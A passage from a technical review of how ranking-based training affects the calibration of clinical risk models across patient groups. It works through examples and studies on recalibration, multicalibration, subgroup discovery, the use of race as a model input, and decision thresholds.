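Later results on tabular data are broadly similar. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) studied multicalibration, which means calibration in many possibly overlapping groups at once. The study used five tabular, two language and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On the tabular data, multicalibration algorithms did not reduce the worst group's calibration error below that of a simple neural network trained in the ordinary way. They did help large image and language models.

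*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves the result in its title, but Hansen and colleagues point out that such proofs assume an idealised training procedure. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports experiments in which minimising the loss often did not achieve multicalibration. Ordinary training is a good starting point for group calibration, but developers still have to check calibration within each group.

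### One map can repair every group

Suppose a developer trains on all pairs of patients, both within and across groups, and the model can represent any function of the features, including group. The score that minimizes the pairwise logistic or squared loss then rises with true risk, so patients with the same score have the same true risk regardless of group. A single increasing map from scores to risks, estimated on all patients together, therefore calibrates the scores in every group.

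So a ranking objective doesn't have to damage one group's calibration more than another's. That happens when the conditions behind this result fail, which they commonly do in three ways.

### Pairs formed only within groups

If a developer compares cases only with non-cases from the same group, training does not determine the constant added to each group's scores. With the logistic loss, the best score for a patient in group g is ln LR_g(x) + β_g, where LR_g is the likelihood ratio within the group and β_g can be any constant.

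In the earlier example, groups A and B have base rates of 2% and 6%. If both constants are zero, an A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, and dividing by A's base odds of 1/49 gives a likelihood ratio of 5.44. A B patient with the same score has the same likelihood ratio, but B's base odds are 3/47, so the patient's odds are 5.44 × 3/47 = 0.35 and the true risk is 26%. If A and B patients are equally common at that score, recalibration on the pooled population gives each of them a risk of 18%, which is 8 percentage points too high for the A patient and 8 too low for the B patient.

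A pooled calibration plot does not show this error. Among 200 such patients, about 36 have the outcome, as an 18% risk implies, but 10 are in A and 26 are in B. The next table repeats the calculation for all patients, with 10,000 in each group and the example cohort's likelihood ratios in both.

| Feature pattern | True risk in A | True risk in B | Risk after pooled recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
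| Low | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 4% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| High | 20% | 43.9% | 33.8% |
| Total cases | 200 | 600 | 368 in A, 432 in B |

Overall, the recalibrated model predicts 800 cases and 800 occur, and the observed rate matches the prediction at every score. But it overestimates the number of cases in group A by 84% and underestimates the number in group B by 28%. Its AUC is 0.837 within each group, the highest possible with these features. Its overall AUC is also 0.837, but the true risks would reach 0.866 because they rank B patients above A patients with the same pattern.

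Restricting the pairs to one group at a time discards group membership as a feature, so these recalibrated risks are the same ones that log loss would produce without it.

Developers routinely train search engines and recommendation systems this way, with each query as a group. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes the pairwise logistic loss over documents that share a query. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) attributes miscalibration to the undetermined constant and describes a common remedy, which is to add a loss on individual predictions to the ranking loss.

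In medicine, the same problem could arise when hospitals train a model jointly without pooling their records. *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation* (2026) explains that the gradient of a pairwise loss depends on data from every site. In its method, each site computes one half of a pair from its own data and uses information that other sites shared earlier for the other half. If developers skipped that exchange, training would compare patients only within the same hospital, and each hospital would get its own arbitrary level of predicted risk.

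A developer can detect the error by comparing patients from different groups who have nearly the same score. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) does this for ranked items, averaging the difference in outcomes over pairs with similar scores. For the tied patients in the example, the observed rates would be 10% and 26%. The test needs many cases near each score in both groups, so it is hard to run when a group is small and the outcome is rare.

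### A model that is too simple

Training on all pairs can still leave subgroups miscalibrated if the model can't represent the true risks. Suppose there are 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and half of each have a certain blood marker. Among men, the risk is 2% without the marker and 18% with it. Among women, it is 10% either way, so both sexes have a base rate of 10%. A developer fits a model with an indicator for women and a weight for the marker, but no interaction between them.

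| Patients | True risk | Log loss | Pairwise logistic loss, shifted | Pairwise logistic loss, best increasing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men without marker | 2% | 6% | 5.4% | 2% |
| Men with marker | 18% | 14% | 13.1% | 14% |
| Women without marker | 10% | 6% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Women with marker | 10% | 14% | 15.2% | 14% |
| Predicted cases, men | 1,000 | 1,000 | 922 | 800 |
| Predicted cases, women | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,078 | 1,200 |

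The log-loss model is wrong for all four kinds of patient, but the group equation keeps its predicted totals right for both sexes. The pairwise model balances misrankings instead of totals. Its single weight for the marker is too small for men and too large for women, so women who have the disease but not the marker rank below many healthy men who have the marker. Fitting offsets this by adding 0.18 to every woman's score on the log-odds scale, although the two sexes have the same base rate.

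Shifting all the scores to get the right overall total leaves an error of 8% in each sex, and a more flexible map makes this worse. An increasing map fitted to everyone's outcomes gives patients risks of 2%, 10% or 14%, each matching the observed rate in the pooled data, but it predicts 800 cases among men and 1,200 among women. The ranking is wrong because men with the marker should be above all women, and an increasing map can't change the order.

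The obvious fix in this example is to let the marker's weight differ by sex. But real models have hundreds of features, and the developer may not know which interactions are missing.

### Training that stops early

The model's weight on group membership usually starts near zero, and training must move it to the right value. In the example with base rates of 2% for A and 6% for B, that value is ln 3.13 = 1.14. If training stops halfway, at 0.57, and the developer then corrects the total predicted risk, the model predicts 2.9% for A and 5.1% for B.

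Log loss has the same weakness, since its group equation holds only once the group's weight has converged. The risk is greater when a developer stops training at the best AUC. A small group appears in few of the pairs that determine AUC, so changing its weight may barely change the AUC, as when the model doubled the odds for 5% of the cohort. Training can therefore stop before the group's average predicted risk is correct.

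### Errors that arise under any loss

Four other problems can miscalibrate a group however the developer trains the model:

- **Omitted features.** If the data don't include the group, or anything that predicts it, patients from A and B with the same features get the same risk even when their true risks differ. Liu and colleagues list this among their three conditions for group calibration. The other two are a rich enough class of models and enough data.
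- **Biased labels.** If doctors record only two-thirds of the cases in group B, its recorded base rate is 4% instead of 6%. Log loss fits the recorded 4%, and a calibration plot drawn from the same records looks fine.
- **Small samples.** Liu and colleagues prove that in some populations the calibration error of any learned score is at least of the order of 1/√(qn), where q is the group's share of n training patients. For a group with 5% of the patients, this is about 4.5 times the corresponding figure for the whole population.
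- **Shifting base rates.** If the outcome becomes more common in one group after training, risks that were right for it become too low.

These errors can look exactly like those a ranking loss causes. Showing that the loss caused a group's miscalibration requires training the same model on the same data with a different loss.

### Choosing clinical models by the worst group's AUC

The closest large experiment in medicine is Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They wanted to know whether a developer can improve predictions for the worst-served group of patients by changing how a model is trained or selected. They compared methods on five prediction tasks from three databases:

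- death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days, for 212,140 patients at Stanford
- death in hospital, for 21,139 intensive-care patients in Boston (the MIMIC-III database)
- death in hospital, for 30,680 intensive-care patients across the United States (the eICU database)

The study grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. Its baseline was a neural network trained on all patients with log loss, and training was stopped and settings were chosen using the average log loss. The study compared this baseline with four alternatives, including training a separate model for each group and drawing equal numbers of patients from each group during training. Another alternative kept the baseline's loss but used the worst group's log loss or AUC to stop training and choose settings.

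The last alternative, *distributionally robust optimisation*, gives more weight during training to groups on which the model does badly. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network to reduce the weighted average of the groups' log losses. Pfohl and colleagues tested five versions, one of which set the weights using each group's 1 − AUC instead of its loss.

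The baseline model for predicting in-hospital deaths at Stanford had an AUC of 0.827. Pfohl and colleagues measured its calibration error with a version of the integrated calibration index and found that it was 0.0027 overall but larger in three groups.

| Patients | Died in hospital | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 0.827 | 0.0027 |
| Black | 2.0% | 0.82 | 0.0065 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.7% | 0.73 | 0.0063 |
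| Aged 75 to 89 | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.0068 |

For the youngest patients, an average error of 0.63 percentage points is nearly as large as their 0.69% risk of death. The AUC for Black patients was about the same as the overall AUC, so it did not reveal their larger calibration error. Some of the difference may be noise, because the test data included about 40 deaths among Black patients and about as many among the youngest. The average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk tends to be larger in small samples, even when a model is perfectly calibrated.

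Choosing models by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by 0.0067 when groups were defined by age or by sex, and by 0.0072 when they were defined by race and ethnicity. It also increased the overall calibration error. It did not raise the worst group's AUC, and only women and patients in the "other" race and ethnicity category had a clear gain in AUC. Since the overall AUC also counts pairs of patients from different groups, much of its improvement probably came from better ranking across groups. Calibration error and log loss improved only for patients aged 30 to 44.

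The other methods rarely did better than the baseline. Drawing equal numbers from each group lowered the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, and separate models lowered it by about 0.003 in the two youngest age groups. Robust optimisation lowered it by 0.0037 in the oldest group, but across age groups it generally worsened calibration, log loss and AUC, especially for younger patients, and the version that used the AUC to set the weights did worst.

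On the remaining tasks, the baseline was best overall and in each group, with few exceptions. For long hospital stays, separate models and some versions of robust optimisation improved overall calibration without lowering the log loss. No method improved on the baseline for readmission, and the baseline was best for deaths in intensive care.

The experiment shows that choosing by AUC can worsen calibration even when the training loss is proper, in line with the results on drug discovery and survival analysis. It did not test training on a pairwise loss, because the network learned from log loss in every version, and AUC affected only which model was kept or how much weight each group received. Pfohl and colleagues argue from theory that training a model directly to maximise AUC is unlikely to produce calibrated predictions, because the objective rewards only the ranking, but they did not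 test this.

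## Recalibrating a ranking model, overall and by subgroup

Developers who train for AUC can still get calibrated probabilities by fitting them after training. In the method Menon and colleagues proposed in 2012, the developer trains a model with a pairwise loss, then uses patients with known outcomes to fit an increasing map from scores to risks. If the scores put patients in order of true risk, the right map recovers the true risks, and the developer loses nothing by training for ranking. The method depends on having suitable data to fit the map, and on one map being right for every group of patients.

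### Three ways to fit the map

*Intercept correction* is the simplest recalibration method. It converts each prediction to its log-odds L, then finds the number a for which the risks 1/(1 + e^−(L + a)) add up to the observed number of cases. Raising a raises every risk, so only one value works. This corrects errors that shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount, such as the arbitrary constant that a pairwise loss leaves in the scores, the effect of class weights, or a change in the base rate.

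The eFalls tool, which estimates an older person's risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission with a fall or fracture, needed an intercept correction. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* reports an AUC of 0.816 in patients from Bradford, but the predicted risks were too high at every level, with a calibration intercept of −0.874. Adding −0.874 to every patient's log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.42, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 9.4%.

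*Platt scaling*, which Friesacher and colleagues used on their networks, adds a slope, so the corrected log-odds are a + bL. With the slope, it can also correct scores that are too spread out or too close together.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the map from score to prediction never decreases. Suppose six patients, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The algorithm starts by using each outcome as that patient's prediction. The second patient's prediction is higher than the third's, so both get the average, ½. The fourth and fifth patients get ½ for the same reason. The predictions are now 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1, which never decrease, so the algorithm stops. A new patient whose score falls between those of two patients gets a prediction between theirs. Menon and colleagues point out that, among all maps that never decrease, this fit minimises every proper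 loss at once.

The next table shows the results of applying the three methods to the scores that different pairwise losses produce in the example cohort, assuming unlimited data. The true risks are 0.5%, 4% and 20%.

| Training loss | Intercept only | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 0.5%, 4%, 20% | 0.5%, 4%, 20% | 0.5%, 4%, 20% |
| Pairwise exponential | 1.3%, 3.6%, 8.4% | 0.5%, 4%, 20% | 0.5%, 4%, 20% |
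| Pairwise squared | 1.6%, 3.1%, 4.5% | 0.4%, 5.2%, 17.7% | 0.5%, 4%, 20% |

Platt scaling only comes close for the squared loss because the scores are not a linear function of the log-odds. Isotonic regression succeeds in every row because all three losses rank the groups correctly. It could not separate two groups if the hinge loss had given them the same score, and none of the three methods can reverse the model's ranking of two patients.

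### How far a good ranking guarantees good probabilities

Menon and colleagues also consider models that can't represent the true risks. Their Proposition 2 says that if a model has an AUC of A on a training set with base rate π, then some model with the same AUC has a mean squared error of at most

½ √(π(1 − π)(1 − A)).

The proof wrongly treats this as a limit on the error of isotonic regression itself. The six patients above are a counterexample. Six of the nine pairs of a case and a non-case are in the right order, so A is 0.667 and the bound is 0.144. But the isotonic fit is off by ½ for four of the six patients, which gives an error of 0.167, and no other increasing map does better. If instead one case ranks below all three non-cases and the other two rank above them, the AUC is the same but the error is 0.125, which is within the bound.

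The bound is also loose for rare outcomes. At a base rate of 2%, a model that assigns everyone a 2% risk has an error of 0.0196, and the bound falls below that only when the AUC exceeds 0.92.

The bound that Narasimhan and Agarwal derive from the shortfall in AUC is sounder. They call the transfer from ranking to probabilities "weak" because the developer has to estimate the map from scores to probabilities from a sample. Estimating it from n patients adds 96√(2 ln n / n), plus a smaller term, to the bound. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, which proves that the method works with enough patients. But it stays above 1, the largest possible squared error, until n reaches about 230,000, so a hospital can't use the bound to work out how many patients it needs.

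Their experiments are more useful for that question. They split two public datasets, 4,601 emails and 3,279 web advertisements, into thirds. They trained a ranking model on one third and discarded those data to simulate having only the finished model. With growing samples from the next third, they either fitted an increasing map to the old model's scores or trained a new logistic regression, and they tested both on the rest. The old model with a new map performed better when the sample was small. With more data the new model caught up, because a map can't improve the old model's ranking. A hospital that has bought a model and has a few hundred outcomes of its own is in a position much like the small-sample case.

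### Tests of ranking first

Menon and colleagues tried their method with linear models on three real problems. The first was to predict errors in following up the results of 8,668 hospital microbiology cultures. The second, from a 1998 competition, was to choose whom to contact in a charity's mail campaign. The third was to recognise a category of document when only some of the positive examples had labels.

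| Method | Hospital: squared error | Hospital: AUC | Charity: profit | Documents: squared error | Documents: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0458 | 0.707 | $13,338 | 0.0579 | 0.984 |
| Logistic regression, then isotonic | 0.0461 | 0.707 | $12,862 | 0.0423 | 0.984 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic | 0.0460 | 0.708 | $13,671 | 0.0419 | 0.983 |

On the hospital data, the ranking loss itself added no meaningful improvement. Almost all of the large improvement shown in the documents came from the isotonic step. Adding that step to ordinary logistic regression did nearly as well, and the remaining gap of 0.0004 is much smaller than the margin of about 0.002 that Menon and colleagues give for each figure. The charity result favours the ranking loss by $333, but it comes from a single test set. On the same data, adding isotonic regression to logistic regression lost $476,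 so differences of this size may be noise.

These tests support a modest version of the reply. Ranking first and fitting the probabilities afterwards did about as well as logistic regression, and the isotonic step sometimes helped a lot. The tests don't show that the first step has to use a ranking loss.

### What recalibration costs

The map must be fitted on patients with the same base rate as the patients who will receive predictions. In the example cohort, a map fitted in a clinic where 20% of patients have the outcome would predict a 34% risk for the middle group, when its risk in general practice is 4%.

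Rare outcomes also make the recalibration map imprecise. With 10,000 patients and 200 cases, the fitted intercept has a 95% margin of error of about 16% in the odds. With 1,000 patients and 20 cases, the corrected odds could be off by a factor of 1.6.

Isotonic regression needs the most data and fits worst at the two ends of the range. Menon and colleagues note that if the highest-scoring patient happens to be a case, the fitted risk at that score is 100%, and every later patient who scores at least as high also gets 100%. At the bottom, every patient who scores below the lowest-scoring case gets 0%. If scores within the example cohort's low group were in random order, about 190 people on average would get 0% despite a true risk of 0.5%.

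A recalibration map also goes out of date. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied this with 40 million online ads shown over ten days, where the outcome was a click. Liu trained three models on five days of data, then recalibrated them for each of the next four days by applying Platt scaling or isotonic regression to data from the six hours before that day. Recalibration cut calibration error by up to 61% when a model was badly miscalibrated, but increased it in 14 to 17 of 48 attempts, depending on the random seed used in training.

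The six-hour samples contained at least 600,000 advertisements, so chance is unlikely to explain the harm. Liu's explanation is that the model's errors on the sample and on the target day were often in opposite directions. In the worst case, the model had predicted too few clicks in the evening sample, so the new map raised its predictions, but the next day's predictions were already too high. When Liu used the preceding twelve hours, recalibration did harm in 3 to 5 of 36 attempts, compared with 13 to 17 for six hours. A sample spread over the same twelve hours but a twentieth of the size did nearly as well. Using a full 24 hours did harm in 9 to 11 attempts, more than with twelve hours, for reasons Liu could not separate. Patterns in medicine change more slowly and there are far fewer outcomes, but a hospital that refits its map on one winter month could make the same mistake.

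Recalibration methods that do not fit the outcomes directly can get even the average risk wrong. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* reports on three published diabetes models in 1,401 people from an Asian population, 7.8% of whom developed diabetes over 13 years. Recalibration lowered one model's mean prediction from 9.8% to 8.5%, but raised that of the Framingham study's model from 2.0% to 16.9%. Fitting an intercept to these people's own outcomes would have made the mean prediction match the observed 7.8%.

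If doctors treat the patients whom a model flags, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the outcome and the model seems to overestimate their risk. Refitting the recalibration map to the recorded outcomes would then lower the predictions for the patients who benefit from being flagged. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

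### One combined loss or two steps

Search engines and advertising companies have worked on this problem for longer than hospitals, because wrong probabilities lose them money. An advertiser's bid is often the predicted chance of a click multiplied by the value of a click, so a model that ranks well but predicts twice as many clicks as occur will make the advertiser overbid. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods in this field into those that recalibrate a model after training and those that train it once on a weighted sum of a ranking loss and a loss on individual predictions, such as log loss.

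When a model is trained on a log loss and a ranking loss together, the two need not conflict. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the log-odds of the true risk minimise both the log loss and the pairwise logistic loss. Adding a constant to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so the log loss sets that constant. Other ranking losses favour a different spread of scores, so the weights on the two losses determine how far the predicted probabilities are from the true risks.

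Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026), in *MLPlatt*, compared the two approaches on 200 million search listings from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. Their method starts with a model trained only for ranking. A second, small neural network then converts the ranking score to a click probability, taking into account the search phrase, the user and the device. A penalty during training keeps the probability rising with the score. The table shows the combined loss, which came from earlier work by other researchers, with the smallest and largest weights on ranking that Bajger and colleagues tried. They measured calibration error separately for each type of device and then averaged the results.

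| Method | Calibration error by device | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, then Platt scaling | 0.0277 | 0.2970 | 0.567 |
| Ranking, then isotonic regression | 0.0263 | 0.2965 | 0.567 |
| Ranking, then MLPlatt | 0.0021 | 0.2896 | 0.635 |
| Combined loss, ranking weight 0.001 | 0.0376 | 0.3060 | 0.650 |
| Combined loss, ranking weight 0.1 | 0.0380 | 0.3124 | 0.636 |

The combined loss gave the best AUC but the worst calibration, with errors about 18 times those of MLPlatt. Even with little weight on ranking, the combined models still needed recalibration in this test. Bajger and colleagues did not recalibrate them. Doing so might have removed most of the error and kept the higher AUC, so it is unclear which first step is better.

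Platt scaling and isotonic regression did badly in this test because they apply the same map to every device and search phrase. On a second dataset, from AliExpress, isotonic regression had a calibration error of 0.071 by country, compared with 0.006 for Platt scaling and 0.003 for MLPlatt.

Recalibration changed profits in Liu's simulated auctions by only −0.21% to +0.26%. The models were already close to calibrated, with errors of about one percentage point or less, and in this type of auction the loss from a small bidding error grows with the square of the error.

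### Separate maps for separate groups

A single recalibration map can produce risks that are calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated for every group in it, for example when developers form training pairs only within groups. A natural fix is to fit a separate map for each group. In the earlier example, with base rates of 2% in group A and 6% in group B, intercepts of −3.89 for A and −2.75 for B recover all six true risks and raise the overall AUC from 0.837 to 0.866.

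Separate maps can also repair errors that no single increasing map can. In the earlier example, a blood marker raises the risk from 2% to 18% in men but leaves women at 10% either way. The model was too simple to capture this difference and ranked patients, from lowest to highest risk, as men without the marker, women without it, men with it, and women with it. An isotonic map fitted to the men gives them risks of 2% without the marker and 18% with it. Women have the same outcome rate at both scores, so a map fitted to them gives them all 10%. Every predicted risk is then correct, and the AUC rises from 0.611 to 0.667.

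This repair reorders patients across groups. Men with the marker move from below women with the marker to above all women. Each map preserves the order within its own group, but not necessarily between groups. Bajger and colleagues avoid this issue because their network uses only information shared by all items in a search listing, such as the device, so the order within a listing can't change. Bai and colleagues allow the map to vary with any feature and preserve order only between items with the same features. They argue that good calibration should correct ranking mistakes. A clinic that puts men and women on one list can expect their relative places to change, and usually to improve if the maps are accurate.

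The maps may not be accurate for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the example cohort has 500 patients and 10 cases, so the margin of error on its intercept is a factor of 1.9 in the odds, in either direction. Recalibrating such a group could easily do more harm than leaving it alone. Groups also overlap. If there is one map for women and another for patients over 75, a woman of 80 has two corrected risks, which the developer needs to reconcile.

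### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, solved the problem of overlap with an algorithm that produces one set of predictions for all groups together. They call a model α-multicalibrated for a list of groups if, in each group, patients with a given prediction have an outcome rate within α of it. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

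1. Sort the predictions into bins.
2. For each group and each bin with enough patients, compare the mean prediction with the observed rate.
3. If the gap is larger than α, add it to every prediction in that group and bin.
4. Repeat until no gap is larger than α.

A developer must save all the corrections and apply them in order to each new patient. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the published outline of the algorithm omits this step.

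Here is one round on groups A and B, starting from the pooled recalibration. Each of the three predictions has its own bin, and α is one percentage point.

| Group and pattern | Patients | Prediction | Observed rate | Correction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 8,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | none |
| A, middle | 1,500 | 7.8% | 4% | −3.8 |
| A, high | 500 | 33.8% | 20% | −13.8 |
| B, low | 7,755 | 1.0% | 1.5% | none |
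| B, middle | 1,561 | 7.8% | 11.5% | +3.7 |
| B, high | 684 | 33.8% | 43.9% | +10.1 |

The algorithm stops after four corrections. The model now predicts 241 cases in A, where 200 occur, and 559 in B, where 600 occur. Before the corrections, it predicted 368 and 432. The remaining error is in the low-risk patients, whose gaps of half a percentage point are within the tolerance even though the model predicts twice the true risk for those in A.

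The algorithm always stops, because each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of patients corrected times the square of the gap. For the 500 high-risk patients in A, the reduction is 0.025 × 0.138² = 0.0005. Since the error can't fall below zero, the algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections larger than α. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* recounts that, for the same reason, multicalibrating a finished model can only lower its squared error.

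The settings matter a great deal when the outcome is rare. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used an α of 0.01, ignored groups with less than 0.1% of the sample, and gives predictions between 0 and 10% as an example of a bin. The low and middle patterns in the table would share that bin. The 9,500 patients in A with these patterns have a mean prediction of 2.1% and an observed rate of 1.1%, so the algorithm would subtract one point from every prediction. This would lower the middle group's prediction to 6.8%, still far too high, and the prediction for the 8,000 low-risk patients to zero. Narrower bins at low risk or a smaller α would avoid this but require more cases.

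Repeated corrections can also overfit. Each correction moves patients into new bins, so later comparisons depend on the results of earlier ones in the same data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting by adding random noise to the comparisons, a technique from privacy research. The sample size their guarantee requires grows as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where α is the allowed error and γ is the smallest group's share of patients. An error of 0.01 in groups of 5% would require trillions of patients, so developers have to test on held-out data instead.

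In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on two established medical scores: the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, they used the records of about 1.0 million and 1.1 million members of Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. They formed groups of at least 5,000 people from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They fitted the corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%.

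Barda and colleagues measured calibration in each group by the ratio between predicted and observed cases, which should be 1. After the repair, this ratio lay between 0.97 and 1.07 for the middle 60% of groups on the cardiovascular score, and between 0.95 and 1.03 on the fracture score. Its variance across groups fell by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and about 95% for the fracture score. The AUC rose very slightly for both. This is strong evidence that the method works in large groups within one health system. It is weaker evidence for other places and later years, because the test patients came from the same system as the patients used for the repair. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, because there had been only theoretical support for a related repair holding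 up under them.

This result seems to conflict with that of Hansen and colleagues, who found that multicalibration rarely improved on ordinary training for tabular data, but the two studies started from different models. Hansen and colleagues repaired models that had just been trained with a proper loss on the same kind of data, while Barda and colleagues repaired scores that others had developed in different populations. A model trained only for ranking is probably more like the scores Barda and colleagues repaired, because its training did not set the level of risk in each group, but neither study tested such a model.

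The algorithm can work even without individual outcomes. Early in the pandemic, *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used it to adjust a baseline model to match published death rates by age and sex. The researchers also planned to match rates for people with particular illnesses, but dropped this because of doubts about the quality of the published figures.

### Finding groups that nobody named

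Multicalibration repairs only the groups it is given, but other methods search the data for groups to add. Neher and Wolfson's "unfairness tree" sorts the patients by each characteristic in turn and compares the cumulative share of observed cases with the cumulative share of predicted cases. In the example with pooled recalibration, group A has 25% of the observed cases and 46% of the predicted ones, a gap of 21 percentage points. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the algorithm shuffles the patients' characteristics relative to their outcomes and predictions 500 times. It then splits the population on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap and repeats the search within each part.

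Because the method compares shares, it misses an error that multiplies everyone's predicted risk by the same factor. A model that triples every risk produces no gap, so the search has to come after a check of overall calibration.

In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree wrongly found a difference 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%, and detected large miscalibration 94% of the time. It missed most small errors at that sample size. Neher and Wolfson then tested six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. All six had AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good overall calibration. For one of them, the tree showed that the model underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. The same model overestimated risk in 5,993 American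 patients with less severe heart attacks. Most groups the trees found involved three or more characteristics, and a developer would be unlikely to list such combinations in advance.

A search over many possible groups will find some that look worse than they are. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) recommends using one part of the data to find the groups and another to measure the error in them. Its trees work with any single measure of performance, including the AUC, so they can help find groups in which a model ranks badly, a problem that recalibration could not fix.

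### Race as an input

To apply a group's map, a clinic has to know which group the patient belongs to. When the groups are racial or ethnic, race or ethnicity affects the prediction, just as it would if it were a model input, and many people object to that.

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) use diabetes screening to argue for including race in risk models. They fitted models with and without race and ethnicity to data on 18,000 American adults from a national health survey. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Earlier research suggested that screening benefits patients whose risk exceeds 1.5%. That model predicted a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but the observed rate among Asian patients with that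 prediction was close to 2%. It predicted 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, against a true rate of 1.3%.

If doctors followed the model without race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one whose expected downsides outweigh its benefits. Removing race harms minority patients here, although it was meant to protect them.

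One argument against using race in a medical formula, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can encourage the belief that racial differences in health are inborn. *Against reflexive recalibration* objects to adjusting a model without asking why it was wrong. For example, researchers found that the Framingham heart disease score overestimated risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and for Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. They recalibrated the score for these groups without discussing the cause. Singling out groups by a sensitive characteristic is also illegal in some contexts, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note. They see an advantage in multicalibration because its groups can be defined by any recorded features.

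Much of this disagreement depends on whether other measurements can replace race in the model. If differences in income, diet or access to care explain the gap, a developer who records them can calibrate the model for every group without using race. If the gap remains, the developer must choose between using race and giving some patients risk estimates that are known to be wrong. According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, newer versions of the British QRISK heart disease score include ethnicity alongside deprivation and other illnesses, and their developers checked calibration in subgroups. A developer who leaves race out of the model can still check calibration by race if the test data include it.

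## When an allocation decision needs calibrated risks

Whether a miscalibrated model harms patients depends on the rule a clinic uses to choose whom to treat. A *threshold rule* treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a set level, such as 10%, so it fails if the predicted risks are wrong near that level. A *capacity rule* treats the k patients with the highest scores, because there are only k beds or appointments. It can work with only a correct ranking, provided that scores are comparable across everyone on the list. A *benefit rule* treats the patients who would gain most from treatment, who aren't always the patients at highest risk. It requires an estimate of the treatment's effect, which a risk model doesn't give.

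### Where the threshold comes from

Let B be the gain from treating a case, and H the harm from treating a non-case, who has the side effects and costs but didn't need the treatment. For a patient with true risk p, treatment is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > H/B.

The expected benefit and harm of treatment are equal when a person's risk is at the decision threshold t = H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating a non-case and B is the benefit of treating a case (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011, *Decision curve analysis revisited*). If B is nine times H, then t = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had already used decision analysis to derive two such thresholds, one for ordering a test and one for treating without a test.

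B and H are hard to measure, but the threshold gives their ratio. A doctor who would treat at 10% and no lower accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each case treated. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin used this ratio to score a model by the decisions it leads to. With TP for the number of cases treated (true positives), FP for the number of non-cases treated (false positives) and n for the number of patients,

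net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everybody has a net benefit of π − (1 − π)t/(1 − t), which is negative whenever the threshold t is above the base rate π. The highest possible net benefit is π, for a model that picks out every case and no one else. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* expresses net benefit in terms of sensitivity, specificity and base rate, so net benefit depends on the base rate even though the ROC curve doesn't.

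Vickers and Elkin's decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds because doctors and patients weigh harms differently. The plot is most useful when one model ranks patients better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and a doctor couldn't choose between them from those two facts alone. Decision curves are still rare in some fields. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, describes them as the exception.

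### The example cohort at a 10% threshold

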